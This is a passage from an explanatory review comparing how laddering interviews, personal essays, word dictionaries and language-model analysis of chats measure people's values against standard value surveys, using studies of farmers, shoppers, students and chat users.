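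## Laddered values compared with value surveys

Very few studies have given the same people both a laddering interview and a value survey. Most research that connects the two sorts the top rungs of people's ladders into a survey's categories, without asking anyone to fill in the survey. The evidence on whether Ruth's ladder would match her survey answers is therefore mostly indirect. One reason for a mismatch, and the one with the most detailed figures, is that when people name what matters to them in a decision, they leave out about half of what they later pick from a list.

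### Sorting ladders into a survey's categories

Leduc, Billaudet and colleagues (2023), in *Farmers’ perceived values in conventional and organic farming*, interviewed 78 farmers in France, Ireland and Sweden, 38 conventional and 40 organic. Each farmer's ladders started from five aspects or keywords that summed up how they farmed or why they chose to farm that way. Some ladders stopped at a consequence, such as profits, without reaching a value.

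Leduc and colleagues sorted the values that did come up into four types adapted from Rokeach. Rokeach had divided instrumental values, the ways of behaving, into moral ones, which people feel guilty about violating, and competence ones, where failure makes people ashamed of their personal inadequacy. He had divided terminal values, the end states, into personal and social ones. The table gives one of the farmers' values for each type. The last column gives the nearest item on the RVS, though the matching is a matter of judgement.

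| Type of value | Example from the farmers | Nearest RVS item |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental, competence | Earn a living | Capable, or ambitious |
| Instrumental, moral | Think about future generations | Responsible |
| Terminal, personal | Life quality | A comfortable life, or happiness |
| Terminal, social | Holistic view | None that is close |

All four answers fit Rokeach's types, but none is an item on his survey, the RVS. The types are so broad that it is hard to think of an answer they would exclude. Any goal is either a way of behaving or an end state, and most goals concern either oneself or other people. The fit therefore doesn't show that a farmer whose ladder ended in "earn a living" would have ranked "capable" or "a comfortable life" highly on the RVS, because no farmer ranked anything. Treating the sorted ladders as support for the survey would also be circular, since Rokeach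 created both the survey and the categories.

Researchers also disagree about whose categories to use. Leduc and colleagues chose Rokeach's, partly because earlier work on farmers had judged Schwartz's too abstract for their decisions. *Possibilities for Expanding the Use of Means-End Chains* (2019) recommends Schwartz's instead, arguing that his list allows comparisons between cultures because it sets values against their opposites, and that Rokeach's doesn't allow such comparisons. Yet Leduc and colleagues used Rokeach's types to compare farmers in three countries. Both choices are defensible for practical reasons, but the ladders didn't show which list was right in either case. "Earn a living" would also fit Schwartz's scheme, as security for a farmer worried about the bank and as achievement for one proud of making the farm pay.

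*How personal and social focused values shape the purchase intention* (2023) compared customers of organic food shops in Germany and Thailand. Researchers interviewed them between February and May 2021, mapped their reasons as means–end chains, and interpreted the results through Schwartz's ten values. Quality of personal life and personal well-being were important in both countries, but the Germans put much more emphasis on the health of the environment and on social responsibility. The environmental answers fit easily under universalism. "Personal well-being" is harder to place because Schwartz has no value of that name. A shopper could mean pleasure, which is hedonism, or staying free of illness, which is closer to security. The PVQ has separate items for hedonism and security.

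A follow-up survey doesn't solve this problem if it asks only about the product. Anastasiadis and van Dam (2014) identified motives for buying organic food in the Netherlands that centred on hedonic, benevolent and universalist values. Their survey of 1,453 people then confirmed that naturalness and environmental friendliness were the main reasons for choosing organic. These are qualities of the food, near the bottom of a ladder. Two shoppers who want organic milk to be natural, one for her children's sake and the other for the soil's, would give the same answer to a question about naturalness.

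Researchers could use the sorting to test how well the survey covers the farmers' values if they allowed some values to match nothing in it. Leduc and colleagues sorted the farmers' answers into attributes, consequences and the four types of value, then grouped them under narrower summary codes drawn from what the farmers said, 105 for the conventional farmers and 109 for the organic ones. Someone who had not worked on the study could compare each code that stands for a value with the 36 items of the RVS and mark those with no counterpart. The share of codes marked would measure how much the survey misses. This test would compare only lists of values, and would not show whether an individual farmer's answers agree across the two methods.

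### Ticking links to listed values

The association pattern technique is halfway between an interview and a survey. *An investigation into the association pattern technique* (ter Hofstede, Audenaert and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a quantitative way to measure means–end chains. The researcher gives people two grids instead of asking them "why". One grid pairs the product's attributes with possible consequences, and the other pairs the same consequences with values. People tick every pair that they think belongs together.

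Suppose Ruth has ticked, in the first grid, that organic milk keeps the children healthy and that buying it means looking after them properly. In the second grid she sees three values from the LOV:

| | Security | Warm relationships | Self-respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The children stay healthy | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Looking after them properly | | ✓ | ✓ |

The researcher joins the grids wherever they share a consequence. Ruth's six ticks produce four chains, two ending in self-respect, one in security and one in warm relationships. Her interview produced a single ladder, and coders had to guess what to call the top of it, but the grids require no guessing because Ruth ticked the values herself. However, she never said that she buys organic milk for the sake of her self-respect. The researcher inferred this by assuming that health leads to self-respect whatever makes the children healthy. Ruth might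 feel proud of their health when it comes from food she chose, but not when it comes from vitamins a doctor prescribed.

The task also gets long quickly. Each person would face 132 pairs (7 × 12 + 12 × 4) with the seven attributes, twelve consequences and four values of the wine-cooler study. The total would rise to 192 with the nine values of the LOV.

The technique can help explain why Ruth's ladder doesn't match her LOV answers. The grids are about milk, as the interview was, but they list the values, so she doesn't have to think of them. If her ticks agreed with the LOV better than her ladder did, a likely reason for the ladder's mismatch would be that she had to recall her values unaided. If they agreed no better, the more likely cause would be that the interview and grids are about milk, while the LOV is about her whole life.

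Borgardt (2018), in *Conventional and Extended Versions of Means-end Chain Theory*, distinguishes soft laddering, in which people answer freely as Ruth did, from hard laddering, which uses structured forms. He reports that published comparisons show convergent validity between the two. But hard laddering includes forms on which people write their own reasons as well as tick-box grids, so this overall result is weak evidence about the effect of showing people values. The two methods could also agree well on attributes and consequences but poorly on values, which require the most abstract thinking.

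*Two means to the same end*, a study of pleasure travel, compared maps from the association pattern technique, in which people tick boxes to show which items they associate, with maps drawn from correlations between survey answers. The technique suited standardized interviews with large numbers of people, and it produced many associations between features of a trip, experiences and personal values. These may be real associations that an interviewer has no time to uncover, or people may tick more boxes because ticking takes less thought than giving a reason.

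*A Means-End Analysis of Linkages* (1998) proposes another check on laddering, which uses correlations between survey answers to test the links between attributes and values. The researcher uses regression, a statistical method for estimating how one score changes with another, to see whether people who give more weight to a value also give more weight to a product's feature. If shoppers who score high on security care more about pesticide residues, that supports a ladder running from residues to security.

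The regression can miss a link that every shopper makes, though, because it compares people with one another, whereas a ladder records each person's reasons. If every shopper in the sample bought organic milk to protect their family and gave family security the top score, every ladder would run from organic to family security. The regression would still find no link, because a score that doesn't vary between people can't explain why some of them care more about organic milk than others. The regression can also find a link that appears in no ladder. Richer shoppers might value achievement more and also buy more organic milk, which would produce a correlation between the two even if none of them thought of organic milk as an achievement.

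### Interviews followed by a survey of the same values

A researcher can also use laddering to write the survey. *A methodology for assessing organizational core values* describes a method for finding the values that motivate an organization's members in their work. The researcher first uses laddering interviews to identify values that might be central, then surveys members about the means–end links among all of them to see which values the others lead to. In validity tests, the values found to be most central were also the most important to members and the most stable over time.

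This is some of the better evidence that a value's place in a means–end structure is related to its importance. If many of a nurse's or an accountant's reasons for their daily tasks lead to "helping clients", that value probably matters a good deal to them. But these tests measured centrality from the survey, not the first interviews. Every survey respondent saw the same list of values, which came from those interviews, so the design could not reveal values that laddering had missed. The design was also meant to describe an organization. Individual employees may each see only part of the structure, and a value can be central for a hospital while many of its nurses put something else first.

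### Both measures from the same people

The strongest test gives each person a laddering interview and a standard value survey, then compares the two for that person. Kitsawad and Guinard's article *Combining means-end chain analysis and the Portrait Value Questionnaire* (2014) applies both instruments to food. As the rest of its title indicates, it studies how values influence what people eat rather than whether the instruments agree. An interview and a questionnaire can each help explain someone's food choices because they capture different things about the person.

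Studies of this kind are too few for any settled estimate of how often a person's laddered value matches their survey score. It is possible to say what such an estimate would need to take into account, starting with coincidence. Imagine that 100 shoppers are interviewed about milk and also answer the PVQ, and that only three values ever come first:

| | First on the ladder | First on the PVQ | Matches expected by chance |
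|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| Benevolence | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| Hedonism | 20 | 20 | 4 |

If the two measures were unrelated, 30% of the 50 shoppers with security on their ladders would have security first on the PVQ, which makes 15 matches. Adding the matches on other values gives 34. Suppose the researcher finds 45 matches. That is only 11 more than chance would produce, out of a possible 66. Dividing 11 by 66 gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.17, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match. Reporting only the 45% would make the methods look much more alike than they are.

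Comparing top values is also a strict test, because it treats a near miss as a complete failure. Ruth's ladder might end in benevolence when benevolence is a close second on her PVQ. A less strict test would be to check, one value at a time, whether shoppers whose ladders reached that value score higher on it, on average, than other shoppers. This would detect agreement even if almost everybody put security first. It would need to correct for each person's general tendency to give high ratings, for the reasons Schwartz gives.

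If a study of this kind found that the two measures often disagreed, the reason would matter, because some explanations would count against the interview and others against the survey. Three are plausible: the product limits which values come up, people fail to recall values that they would recognise, or coders choose the wrong category.

### The effect of the topic

Some values are unlikely to come up in an interview about milk. *Abstraction and Product Categories as Explanatory Variables for Food Consumption* examined this with three foods that differed in when buyers can judge their qualities. Some qualities, like the colour of an apple, are visible before purchase. Others become clear only on eating, and some, such as whether a farm followed organic rules, can't be checked even then. The results suggest that food choices have an emotional component that can become more complex and abstract.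 If so, the values found by laddering depend partly on which food the researcher picked.

According to Borgardt, research has found that asking people what they prefer brings out the more abstract parts of a means–end chain, while asking what differences they perceive brings out the more concrete parts. Two interviewers could therefore discuss the same carton of milk with Ruth and reach different levels of the chain.

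The farmer interviews provide a less direct test because they all covered the same subject, the farmer's system of production, and much of what the farmers said reflects it. Profits were a central idea on the maps of both conventional and organic farmers in Ireland, and "earn a living" appeared among the values of farmers in several groups. A farmer might well have ranked family security or true friendship above anything to do with money on the RVS without contradicting an interview about running a farm.

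However, the interview topic didn't completely determine the answers. Conventional farmers in Ireland talked about preserving traditions and passing on the farm. On the map for Swedish organic farmers, sustainability led to thinking about future generations. Terminal social values were less prominent among the Irish organic farmers than among the French. These differences suggest that people bring their own values to the same topic, but the three samples also differed in other ways. The Swedish organic farms averaged 291 hectares and the Irish ones 53. The Swedes were interviewed by phone and the Irish on Zoom. The French results come from only five conventional and six organic farmers.

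If the topic causes the mismatch, laddering each person on cars, holidays and jobs as well as milk should reduce it. The values they mention most often should then better match the ones they rank highest in the survey. If the match didn't improve, the topic would be a poor explanation.

### Values people recognise but don't recall

The best figures on recall come from research on decisions. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students what they wanted from an important choice, then showed them a list and asked what they had left out. The study compares naming what matters with recognising it on a list, which is one of the main differences between laddering and value surveys. The evidence is indirect, because the study used neither method.

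In their first study, 84 full-time MBA students imagined that they were choosing a business school and wrote down every objective relevant to the decision, on a page with room for 19. The researchers then gave them a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as personal growth, the availability of electives and the school's location. The students ticked all that were relevant to them and marked the ones that matched something they had already written. Ticked objectives without a match counted as recognised only with the help of the list. Finally, the students ranked their top ten.

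The second study repeated this with executive MBA students and a slightly longer list, but collected the final rankings by email about a week later. The third study was about a decision the students had not yet made, the choice of a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives before sending them in. The researchers sent a reminder halfway through and encouraged them to consult other people.

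| | Choosing a school | Choosing a school, ranking a week later | Choosing an internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Ticked as relevant, on average | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already named without help | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In all three studies, people had named fewer than half of the objectives they later ticked, and a week of thinking made almost no difference.

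The missing objectives were often important ones. In the first study, 10% of the students had failed to name the objective they later ranked first, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. In the second, 35% had missed their most important objective and 79% at least one of their top five. The internship students rated each objective from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to those they had named and 6.8 to those they had only recognised. For comparison, "helps me improve my communication skills", which only five students had ticked, averaged 4.7.

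Bond and colleagues suggest that the jump from 10% to 35% came from the delay. Students in the first study ranked their objectives immediately after seeing which ones they had thought of, and may have favoured those to appear competent. Students in the second study ranked theirs a week later, when they were less likely to remember which were their own. This explanation is reasonable, but the second study also used a longer list and different students, who named fewer objectives to begin with, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the delay.

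The list may also have suggested objectives that people didn't already hold. Someone who has never thought about alumni support might tick it because it sounds like something a sensible applicant would want. Bond and colleagues reply that the answers were anonymous, and that people would be unlikely to give high importance to objectives they had ticked for show. They also added "allows me to mentor other employees" to the internship ratings, though no student had named it and it was not on the master list. It averaged only 2.9, so the students weren't giving high ratings to everything. This is good evidence that they rated objectives carefully, but weaker evidence that they ticked them carefully.

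A weaker objection is that the students stopped writing early out of laziness. If they had, those who named the fewest objectives should have recognised the most afterwards, but in the first study the correlation between the two numbers was slightly positive (0.18) and not statistically significant. The students' matching also probably made their recall look better than it was. Bond and colleagues accepted the students' matches at face value, even when one internship student claimed that "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" was the same objective as meeting senior managers.

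These objectives are much narrower than values, so it is risky to apply the 50% figure to laddering. It is easier to imagine people forgetting that they want good electives than forgetting that they care about their family. A case study in the same paper may show whether breadth matters. In 1995 Keeney began working with Seagate Software, a new company assembled from about a dozen acquired firms. He spoke to 12 of its executives for about an hour each, asked about kinds of objective that they had barely mentioned, and sent them written lists to correct. Their combined answers gave 39 specific objectives in eight categories, such as those for customers, employees and shareholders.

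On average, an executive named 14 of the 39 specific objectives, or 36%, but mentioned at least one objective in just over five of the eight categories, or 65%. People covered the broad categories much better than the details, and a value such as security is more like a category than a specific objective. The Seagate figures may also exaggerate forgetting. The managers agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted, but this doesn't show that each of them would have ticked all 39 objectives as their own. For example, Keeney's questions covered objectives for society, but only one executive in 12 named any. The others may not have had society in mind even after a prompt, or may have thought it was not the company's business.

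A laddering interview makes a different, and in some ways smaller, demand on memory. Ruth doesn't have to list everything she values, only explain one preference at a time, and each answer gives her a cue for the next. But an interview that follows a few preferences upward has no step for checking whether any values are missing. Ruth might climb from organic milk to family every time and never mention nature, though she would immediately recognise it on the PVQ as a reason for buying organic. *Methodological considerations on the means‐end chain analysis revisited* directly supports this worry. It compares ways to analyse means–end data and concludes that something a respondent doesn't mention can still be important to them.

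Interviewers can reduce the problem. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports three experiments on helping people name more objectives. The experiments tested sample objectives, organizing the task by category, and challenging people to do better, with or without a warning that important objectives were missing. Category names and a challenge combined with the warning each increased the number of objectives without lowering their quality. The other methods helped less. Interviewers could add a warning to a laddering interview without much harm. Category names would be more of a compromise, because asking "And is there anything to do with nature, or tradition?" suggests values to people, as a survey does.

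A follow-up question could help separate poor recall from the effect of the topic. After the interview, the researcher would show Ruth the survey's values and ask which of them also influence her choice of milk. Suppose nature ranks high on her PVQ but is missing from her ladder. If she now says it is one of her reasons, she probably failed to recall it during the interview. If she says nature matters to her but doesn't influence her choice of milk, it didn't belong on her ladder. Her answer would not be conclusive, since the list might have suggested a reason she didn't have before, but asking her to describe a time she acted on that reason would reduce this risk.

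### The coders' part in a match

Coding decisions can create a mismatch between measures or hide one. Leduc and colleagues had three people independently code 20% of the farmers' material. The coders agreed on 75% of it for the conventional farmers and 73% for the organic ones. The team discussed the disputed codes, revised the list and tried again, with similar results. If roughly a quarter of answers could reasonably go under another code, some apparent mismatches between a person's ladder and survey will result from how the answers were coded. The figures cover the whole ladder, including attributes like "low-intensive", so they don't measure the reliability of the value codes alone.

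Researchers must also judge which rung an answer belongs on. Irish farmers sometimes gave quality of life as a starting reason for choosing their system, although it also appears at the top of the Irish maps as a terminal value. "Suited to farm context" is a consequence for French organic farmers but an attribute for Swedish conventional ones. If the same answer can go at the bottom or the top of a ladder depending on when the person gave it, the researcher's classification rules partly determine whether that person has a laddered value to compare with the survey.

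Broader codes make a match between laddered and surveyed values more likely. *Methodological considerations on the means‐end chain analysis revisited* reports that keeping answers at a basic level led to different results from condensing them into wider groups, with information both gained and lost. Software packages also used different procedures to combine people's answers. If ten Schwartz values were equally common, two unrelated measures would match by chance 10% of the time. If the researcher merged the ten into four equally common groups, the measures would match 25% of the time. A team that tried several levels of grouping and reported the one with the best match could show respectable agreement even if the measures were barely related.

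Coders face an even greater temptation when they know the survey result. A coder who has seen that benevolence is Ruth's highest PVQ score will find it easy to read "It's my job to see that they eat well" as benevolence, while one who has seen a high achievement score might notice the word "job". Researchers can prevent this by coding the ladders before anyone looks at the surveys, fixing the categories in advance and allowing coders to write "no counterpart". They could also ask Ruth to read descriptions of the ten values after the interview and say which came closest to what she meant. She would still be choosing from a list, as on a survey, but she would be using it to label her own answer.

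## Values people describe in their own words compared with their survey scores

If a researcher asked Ruth to write a page about what matters most in her life, she would have to think of the values herself, as she did in the interview about milk, but nobody would keep asking her why. Several studies have collected writing or conversation from people who also filled in one of Schwartz's surveys. None included a laddering interview, so the evidence is indirect, but they compare each person's own words with that person's survey scores, and the larger ones cover hundreds of people.

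### Essays about values and the Schwartz Value Survey

For *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd, Wilson and colleagues recruited 767 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one online survey, each person filled in the SVS, wrote about the central values that guide their life, and wrote about everything they had done in the past seven days. The tasks came in random order, and people wrote for at least six minutes on each topic. Boyd and colleagues corrected the SVS scores for each person's average rating, as Schwartz recommends.

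The researchers used the meaning extraction method, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, rather than deciding in advance which values to look for in the essays. Software first removes rare words and function words, such as "the" and "so". If people who write "God" also tend to write "church" and "Bible", those words form a theme, which the researchers then name. The values essays produced 16 themes, including faith, empathy, family, work and honesty. The behaviour essays produced 27, including chores, gaming and pet care. A person's score on a theme is the percentage of their words that belong to it, so four empathy words in a 100-word essay give a score of 4%.

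These scores were only weakly related to the SVS. Boyd and colleagues counted a theme and a survey value as linked if they shared at least 1% of their variation, which means a correlation of at least 0.1, positive or negative. People who wrote more about religion scored higher on tradition and lower on self-direction. Those who used more words about honesty scored higher on benevolence, and those who used more words about learning and understanding scored higher on universalism. But half of the 16 themes had no link this strong to any of the ten survey values. One of these was work, which a reader of Schwartz might have expected to correlate with achievement.

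The values essays predicted what people wrote about their week better than the survey did. By the same standard, the SVS values were linked to 6 of the 27 behaviour themes and the essay themes to 14. Chance does not explain the gap, even though there were more essay themes than survey values and so more opportunities to find a link. In a sample of 767, chance alone would produce about two or three correlations this large among the 432 pairings of essay and behaviour themes, and one or two among the 270 pairings for the SVS. Most of the links were small, though, and 11 behaviour themes had no link to either measure.

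### Do the essays really predict behaviour better?

Boyd and colleagues conclude that questionnaires are "inadequate for painting an accurate picture of individual mental life". They add that the Schwartz Value Survey isn't inherently inferior and that any values questionnaire would probably show similar discrepancies.

However, the comparison favours the essays, because participants wrote about their values and their behaviour in the same session, and nobody observed the behaviour. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the two essays share a method that the SVS doesn't use. Someone who likes writing about their children will probably do so in both essays, which raises the correlation between them without affecting the survey scores.

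Some value themes share words with behaviour themes. "Child" belongs to the family theme in the values essays and the family-care theme in the behaviour essays. "Spend" and "money" belong to both a value theme that Boyd and colleagues call indulgence and a behaviour theme about finances. If Ruth wrote "I want each child of mine to be happy" in one essay and "I took my youngest child to the dentist" in the other, both her family scores would go up. A correlation between these scores might mean that people who value family spend more time on it, or only that parents mention their children in both essays.

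In a second project, Boyd and colleagues applied the value themes to the Facebook status updates of 130,828 people, of whom 1,260 had also taken the SVS. The value themes again had far more links to behaviour themes than the survey did. The researchers had removed the words that the value and behaviour themes had in common, a step they do not describe for the essays, but related words remained. Someone who often writes "God" and "faith" will probably also write "pray" and "worship", which counted towards a behaviour theme about religion. The value and behaviour scores also came from the same posts, so they shared even more of their method than the scores from the two essays did.

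A fairer test would use observed behaviour, or at least reports that didn't come from an essay. Boyd and colleagues also asked closed questions about recent behaviour, and they report in a footnote that the answers corresponded very strongly with the behaviour essays. They don't report how well the values essays and the SVS each predicted those answers. If the values essays had predicted them better too, shared wording could not have been the reason.

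The weak links between the essays and the SVS also have more than one explanation. Boyd and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with one respondent, Participant Z, who writes about behaving morally towards everyone, working hard, earning money honestly and keeping a positive attitude. They say this person's SVS scores show no particularly strong or cohesive values, while the essay scores strongly indicate guiding principles. For instance, Participant Z scores 4.76% on the work theme, compared with an average of 1.10%.

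The essay is 84 words long, so 4.76% of it is four words. Judging by the examples listed for the theme, they are "work", "hard" and two uses of "best", one in a sentence about keeping a positive attitude and the other in "hoping for the best". Participant Z's highest score, for personal growth, seems to come entirely from the words "life" and "live". The SVS scores are more informative than Boyd and colleagues suggest. Power is 1.72 points below Participant Z's average rating, which fits an essay about treating people decently, and self-direction is 0.88 above it.

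The study shows that essays and surveys give different pictures of the same people's values. This doesn't establish that the surveys are inadequate, because counting words may have missed much of what people wrote in their essays.

### Scoring text with Schwartz's ten values

Themes drawn from a set of essays may not match Schwartz's values, which makes weak correlations hard to interpret. In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020) started instead from the ten values. Experts sorted words from value questionnaires, synonym lists and lists of common words on the web into the ten categories. The researchers then kept only words that tended to occur with others from the same category in at least two of four large text collections, which included fiction and blogs. The final dictionary has 1,068 words, each assigned to a single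 value.

To score a text, software counts how often the words for each value appear and divides by the text's length. It then subtracts the text's overall rate of value words, much as Schwartz subtracts a person's average rating. The dictionary measures how much someone writes about a value, whether approvingly or not. "Safe" and "danger" both count towards security, on the assumption that people who care about security mention both more often. This method can miscount words because it ignores context. For example, "act" counts towards self-direction even in a review of a play.

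Ponizovskiy and colleagues tested the dictionary on the essays and Facebook updates that Boyd and colleagues had collected. The table gives the correlation between each person's text score and SVS score for the same value:

| Value | Essays | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Universalism | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Self-direction | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Hedonism | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Benevolence | 0.18 | 0.07 |
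| Achievement | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Stimulation | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Conformity | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| Security | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Power | −0.02 | −0.04 |

The average correlation is 0.16 for the essays and 0.07 for Facebook. Ponizovskiy and colleagues summarize their results as correlations of about 0.1 to 0.4 for seven of the ten values, but the figures near 0.4 come from a separate comparison of whole value profiles.

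Unreliable scores would lower these correlations, as Spearman's formula predicts, but how much depends on which estimate of the dictionary's reliability is right. Its internal consistency, the degree to which words for the same value occur in the same texts, averages 0.94. If the SVS has a reliability of 0.7, the highest correlation to expect is about 0.81, and correcting the essay average of 0.16 raises it only to 0.20. But the 0.94 may be too high, because long texts contain more words of every kind. Ponizovskiy and colleagues also compared what 1,235 bloggers wrote in two different years, typically about eight months apart. After the correction for overall use of value words, the scores correlated at only 0.32 on average. Using 0.32 as the dictionary's reliability lowers the highest expected correlation to about 0.47 and raises the corrected average to 0.34.

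Even a correlation of 0.34 is modest for two measures of the same ten values. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the two essays together averaged only about 200 words per person and the dictionary scored them as one text, so what Ruth wrote about going to the supermarket would have counted along with what she wrote about her principles. But correcting for unreliability could not produce agreement on power or security, where the correlations are practically zero.

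Some text scores correlated more strongly with a different survey value than with their own. In the essays, writing about benevolence correlated slightly more with survey scores for conformity (0.19) than for benevolence (0.18). On Facebook the gap was wider (0.15 and 0.07). These results fail Campbell and Fiske's requirement that two measures of the same value correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of other values. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that social pressure discourages people from writing about power and encourages them to write about kindness, so benevolent language is partly a sign of conformity. This would explain the pattern, but they did not test it.

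Ponizovskiy and colleagues also compared whole profiles, meaning the order of the ten values in a person's text and in the same person's survey. The average similarity was 0.41 for the essays and 0.33 for Facebook. However, most people rate benevolence highly and power low, so one person's essay would somewhat resemble even a stranger's survey. After they removed the average profile, the similarity fell to 0.20 for the essays and 0.10 for Facebook. They cite a study in which someone close to a person filled in a survey about that person's values. The similarity to the person's own answers was 0.80, or 0.66 without the average profile. Ruth's sister could therefore predict Ruth's SVS answers much better than someone applying the dictionary to Ruth's writing, though the sister would have the advantage of answering a survey.

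Value scores from text and surveys agree only partly. Women used more benevolence words than men and fewer words about power and achievement, which matches survey findings. But they also used fewer universalism words, while in surveys women usually rate universalism higher than men do. Ponizovskiy and colleagues speculate that public discussions of broad social issues are less welcoming to women. If so, a low text score for universalism may reflect how free people feel to join those discussions as well as how much they value universalism.

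### What a language model infers from casual conversation

A method that takes context into account might recover more about people's values from the same text than a dictionary can. But when Ponizovskiy and colleagues accounted for negations such as "not", the average correlation in the essays fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.14. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can use much more of the context.

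In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people talked to a chatbot named Day over several weeks. The researchers instructed Day to chat like a good friend and bring up new topics, but their instructions did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, about topics such as exams, cooking, video games and trouble at work. They also took the revised PVQ, which measures 19 narrower values with three items each. A language model read each person's messages, answered the same 57 items on that person's behalf and gave a reason for every answer.

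The model chose exactly the same answer as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 63.6% of the time. Two people who picked answers at random would be within one point of each other 44% of the time. The chance figure is higher still if most answers fall near the top of the scale, as they often do for values. Yun and colleagues therefore also report a weighted kappa for each value, which works like the kappa described earlier but gives partial credit for near misses:

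| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Concern for nature | 36.5% | 69.8% | 0.26 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Security of society | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Independent thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The percentages can be misleading. For independent thought, the model's ratings were within one point of the participants' in three out of four cases, but agreement was no better than chance. This is probably because the model and nearly all participants rated independent thought highly, so the model's ratings did not distinguish those who cared more about it. Humility had a much lower percentage but the highest kappa. Across all 19 values, the average kappa is about 0.25.

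Yun and colleagues also report a rank correlation of about 0.58 between the model's value scores and the survey's. This looks much better than the dictionary's results, but some of the correlation may arise because most people rank values in a similar order. The sample was also small and limited to people in their twenties whom the researchers found through their own networks. Yun and colleagues treat the figures as descriptive. The conversations date from 2025, and newer models may make better inferences.

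Several of the model's mistakes came from assuming that people didn't care about values they hadn't mentioned. One participant rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model rated it 2 because the subject had never come up. Another rated caring for nature 6, but the model rated it 2. He had talked to Day about meditation and expected the model to see the connection. Bond and colleagues' students left out important objectives even when asked directly, so an omission in a casual chat is even weaker evidence.

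The model also inferred too much from small details. It took a participant's cheap kebab lunch as a sign that he didn't care about wealth, though he had rated being wealthy at 5. It gave a woman who had written that she was embarrassed to exist a 6 for wanting never to be shamed. She had given herself 3 and explained that she didn't really care what other people thought of her. A laddering interviewer could have settled either case with a follow-up question.

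Participants then compared two charts of their values, one based on their survey answers and one produced by the model, without being told which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the survey chart represented them better, and five preferred the model's. If they had been guessing, there would have been only about a 1 in 50 chance of 15 or more choosing the survey chart. This is good evidence that they recognised themselves in the survey, but weaker evidence that the survey was right, because anyone who misjudged their own values in the questionnaire would probably misjudge them again when comparing the charts.

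One woman preferred the model's chart because she realised she had misread some of the survey questions. Another who preferred it said that, as a Korean, she tended to choose answers in the middle of the scale and would be more opinionated if she took the survey again. But the model's explanations could also persuade people too easily. The man who had rated national security at 5 read the model's reasoning and began to agree that he didn't think about it. He may have learned something about himself, or just been swayed by a fluent argument.

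In a separate task, a language model represented people about equally well from their chats and from their survey scores. It answered questions on each person's behalf, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society, and participants rated how much each answer was like them, from 1 to 6. The averages for the three kinds of question ranged from 4.80 to 4.95 for answers based on chats, and from 4.50 to 4.85 for answers based on surveys. Answers based on random values averaged between 3.35 and 3.70. The chat-based answers may have scored slightly higher partly because the chats also showed the model how each person writes.

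### One person and several audiences

Day was a single listener, and people talk differently to different people. Ruth might write to her mother about health and safety, to her manager about deadlines, and to an old friend about going dancing. A researcher who read only her messages to her manager would get a lopsided picture of her values.

Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, looked for such differences in the real messages of 18 people. Each participant supplied three to seven chat histories, 79 in all, from services such as WhatsApp and Slack. Software split each history into conversations wherever two hours passed without a message, and a language model rated how strongly the participant expressed each of Schwartz's ten values in each conversation. The model could answer "no data" if a conversation contained no evidence about a value. In pilot tests without this option,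 models gave low ratings to values that had not come up, the same mistake Yun and colleagues saw.

If people express different values to different audiences, we should be able to identify the audience from the values alone. Koo and colleagues built a profile of each relationship from 70% of its conversations, then matched some of the remaining conversations to the profile they most resembled. They chose the right relationship 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance, and did better than chance for 16 of the 18 participants. The differences between audiences are therefore systematic, although most conversations were matched to the wrong relationship.

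Participants also recognised many of the differences. Before seeing any results, they rated their agreement with up to ten statements such as "I show more achievement toward my adviser than toward my friends". Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the model on the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Koo and colleagues had chosen the largest differences for each person, so agreement would probably be lower for smaller ones.

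People's topics and roles change with their audience, so these results don't show that the listener alone changes which values people express. One man's messages scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible, where there was little else to discuss. Another man uploaded chats from two student projects. He scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in the one he led, which he attributed to having to direct people. To isolate the effect of the audience, a researcher would need to compare conversations about the same subject with different people, such as Ruth explaining her choice of milk to her mother and to a colleague.

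Whether this variation is error depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the aim is to estimate Ruth's general priorities, as the SVS does, her messages to her manager are like a test with too few questions, and the remedy is to sample more of her relationships. One participant in the study said that the chat closest to his PVQ profile was from his longest relationship, which covered the most of his life. If the aim is to predict how Ruth will behave at work, averaging in her messages to her mother would lose useful information.

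Koo and colleagues argue that researchers should not automatically treat what people express as a noisy measure of an underlying trait. Their participants understood that the two can differ. One said that he valued achievement far more than his messages suggested. Another thought that her stable values described her, while those that varied most between relationships described how she treated different people. If stable values are closer to a person's general priorities, they should match survey scores better than variable ones do, but testing this would need more people than the study had.

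But some of the variation is error. The model mistook one participant's jokes about a horror film for real threats and religious language. Chat histories are also incomplete. One man texted his friends but phoned his father about anything important, and the absence of those calls from his chat history isn't evidence of his values or of how he presents himself to his father.

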